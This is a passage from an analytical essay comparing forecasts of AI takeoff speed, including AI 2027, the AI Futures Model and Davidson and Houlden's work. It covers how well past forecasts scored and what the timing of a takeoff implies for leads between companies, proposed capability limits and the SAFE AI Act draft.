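At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, the ratio is 0.89. Their full range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, gives ratios from 2.8 down to 0.6. The figures for *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model both fall within that range, so these forecasts differ from one another by less than Davidson and Houlden's own uncertainty.

Takeoff is slower in the AI Futures Model than in *AI 2027* mainly because AI's research taste improves more slowly in the later model, which reduces acceleration. Growth in computing power, which the earlier forecast left out, partly offsets this. Lifland can therefore expect superintelligence within about two years even though better taste alone would not sustain acceleration in his median case.

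The date of full coding automation moved for more varied reasons. Using Lifland's median inputs, the team estimates a delay of about five years. About two of those years come from AI helping research less before coding is automated. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power in experiments, and other revised inputs each add about one year.

Davidson and Houlden disagree with *AI 2027* about several factors, most of all the peak. The different baselines explain only part of that gap. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes one way to reach a 2,500-fold speed-up. AI would have to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that might have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. According to the essay, any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

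It is harder to say how far Clancy disagrees with any of them, because he forecasts the economy and his headline doesn't address four of the five factors. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI software to improve a thousandfold in a year, if they thought factories, regulation or slow experiments would keep that improvement from reaching the rest of the economy. Some doubts are only about the date. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI still lacks several core abilities, but they discuss an eventual acceleration of perhaps tenfold once it has them.

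### What a forecasting record can show

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

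This is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than most people expected, and a reason to give less weight to the forecasters who missed by the most, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $25 billion to $100 billion in a year. Revenue may have doubled every six months, or it may have reached only $30 billion by the middle of the year and then more than tripled. A forecast of $60 billion for the end of the year is off by the same amount in both cases, but growth accelerated only in the second. FrontierMath has the added problem that a score of 94% has almost no room left to rise.

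The record also covers a period when people still directed most AI research, so nobody can yet score a forecast of what happens after full automation.

Forecasters could make the shape easier to check by predicting the same quantity for several dates, or by predicting the pace of progress directly. *AI 2027* did the latter. Lifland recalls in the interview that it predicted AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast by October is similar, although METR used a different baseline and measured progress as a whole. Even an accurate figure for early 2026 does not make the scenario's peak of 2,000 times any more likely to be right.

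### Decisions that depend on different factors

Suddenness matters most to governments that want time to react. One reader of the essay on "slow" takeoff suggests measuring the time between senior officials realising that superintelligence may be coming and AI becoming able to take over the world if it tried. Governments could take unprecedented action in that period. The gradual curve in the earlier example gives them years of evidence that progress is speeding up, but on the sudden curve most of the extra progress arrives within three months, perhaps before officials agree that anything has changed.

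The value of a lead depends on both the growth rate and the plateau. Suppose two companies follow the same curve, one three months behind the other. On the gradual curve, the leader is 0.75 years of progress ahead from year 5, about a sixfold advantage in effective compute. It keeps that advantage for three years. On the sudden curve, the lead grows to 2.25 years of progress, a nearly 180-fold advantage in effective compute, but disappears three months later when the second company reaches the same plateau. A government that feared a rival's permanent dominance would worry more about the gradual curve, but the sudden curve would be more dangerous if a brief advantage were enough to disable an opponent's computers or weapons.

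Who gains power depends on which feedback loops accelerate. In Davidson and colleagues' account, a software explosion would probably happen first in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If an explosion also needed better chip technology, countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would share that power. If it needed new factories as well, power would spread more widely, and China and the Gulf states might play a larger part because they have strong industry and more permissive regulation. Even together, the five factors don't show whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest, which was the question Hanson cared about most. The best AI system could follow the same curve whether one company was far in front or twenty were level.

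Proposals to limit the pace of AI also target different factors. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. They would act as temporary plateaus but wouldn't control how quickly AI moved from one to the next. If the limits were one year of progress apart, moving between them would take at least four months on the gradual curve but could take only about 40 days on the sudden curve, leaving little time to prepare a review.

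The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government restrict growth itself, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The effect of a limit would depend on the period over which officials measure growth. Both example curves stay within a limit of three years of progress per year, but the sudden one would exceed a limit of nine months of progress per quarter. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on the day a superhuman coder appeared, the takeoff in *AI 2027*'s median forecast would end five months before those measures started. With Lifland's two-year median, they would apply for the last six months of the takeoff.

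Either kind of limit needs a reliable measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which, as Kaplan objected, leaves out the gains from later training. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times. This would avoid measuring capability, but officials would learn little from it about where progress would stop.

### The case for a single figure

A single figure is easy to remember, and researchers can average it across many forecasters and later compare it with what happened. Todd could score forecasts of revenue and test results because forecasters had named a number and a date. A forecast of all five factors needs definitions and baselines for each, and the empty cells in the comparison above suggest that few people are ready to provide them.

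A single figure would also be enough if the factors always moved together, since knowing one would reveal the rest. There is reason to expect some correlation, because higher returns to research both make acceleration more likely and raise the peak growth rate. One reader of the essay on "slow" takeoff lists six separate properties of a takeoff, including its duration, smoothness and the role of hardware, and says they are closely correlated. For instance, if AI becomes superhuman very soon after it becomes useful, it has little time to affect the economy first.

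A single figure for takeoff speed works better for one feedback loop than for all three. Software is likely to have the most sudden transition but is also the least likely to keep accelerating, so averaging suddenness and acceleration across the loops would hide the most important difference between them.

Researchers also disagree about how takeoff speed relates to when powerful AI arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon. In the AI Futures Model, an early date goes with a fast takeoff, though Kokotajlo doubts that link. Until someone settles this, an early date for powerful AI is not evidence of either a fast or a slow takeoff.
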